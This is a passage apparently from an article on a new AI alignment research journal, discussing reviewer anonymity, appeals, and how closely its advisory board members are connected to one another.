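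Fair treatment will also be hardest to guarantee for the most original work. If Soares is right that researchers with different intuitions can rarely help one another, a reviewer who favors a rival research direction may think the paper's whole question is misguided. Reviewers remain anonymous unless the journal accepts the paper, and the founders acknowledge that a reviewer could unjustly cause a good paper to be rejected without being identified. Authors can appeal to the full editorial board, and members of the advisory board may hear complaints about the editors.

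That board shows how closely connected alignment researchers are. Its seven members include Paul Christiano, Scott Aaronson, and Victoria Krakovna, who won a prize in Christiano's ELK contest. Aaronson and a co-author wrote about a conjecture from Christiano's organization in one of the ODYSSEY papers that the founders used to illustrate reviewer abstracts. These ties aren't improper, since experts on a narrow subject usually know one another. But if the journal mostly recruits reviewers from the same circle, it will give the community's existing opinions a more official form. The academics on its board could help it find reviewers who don't already share those opinions.
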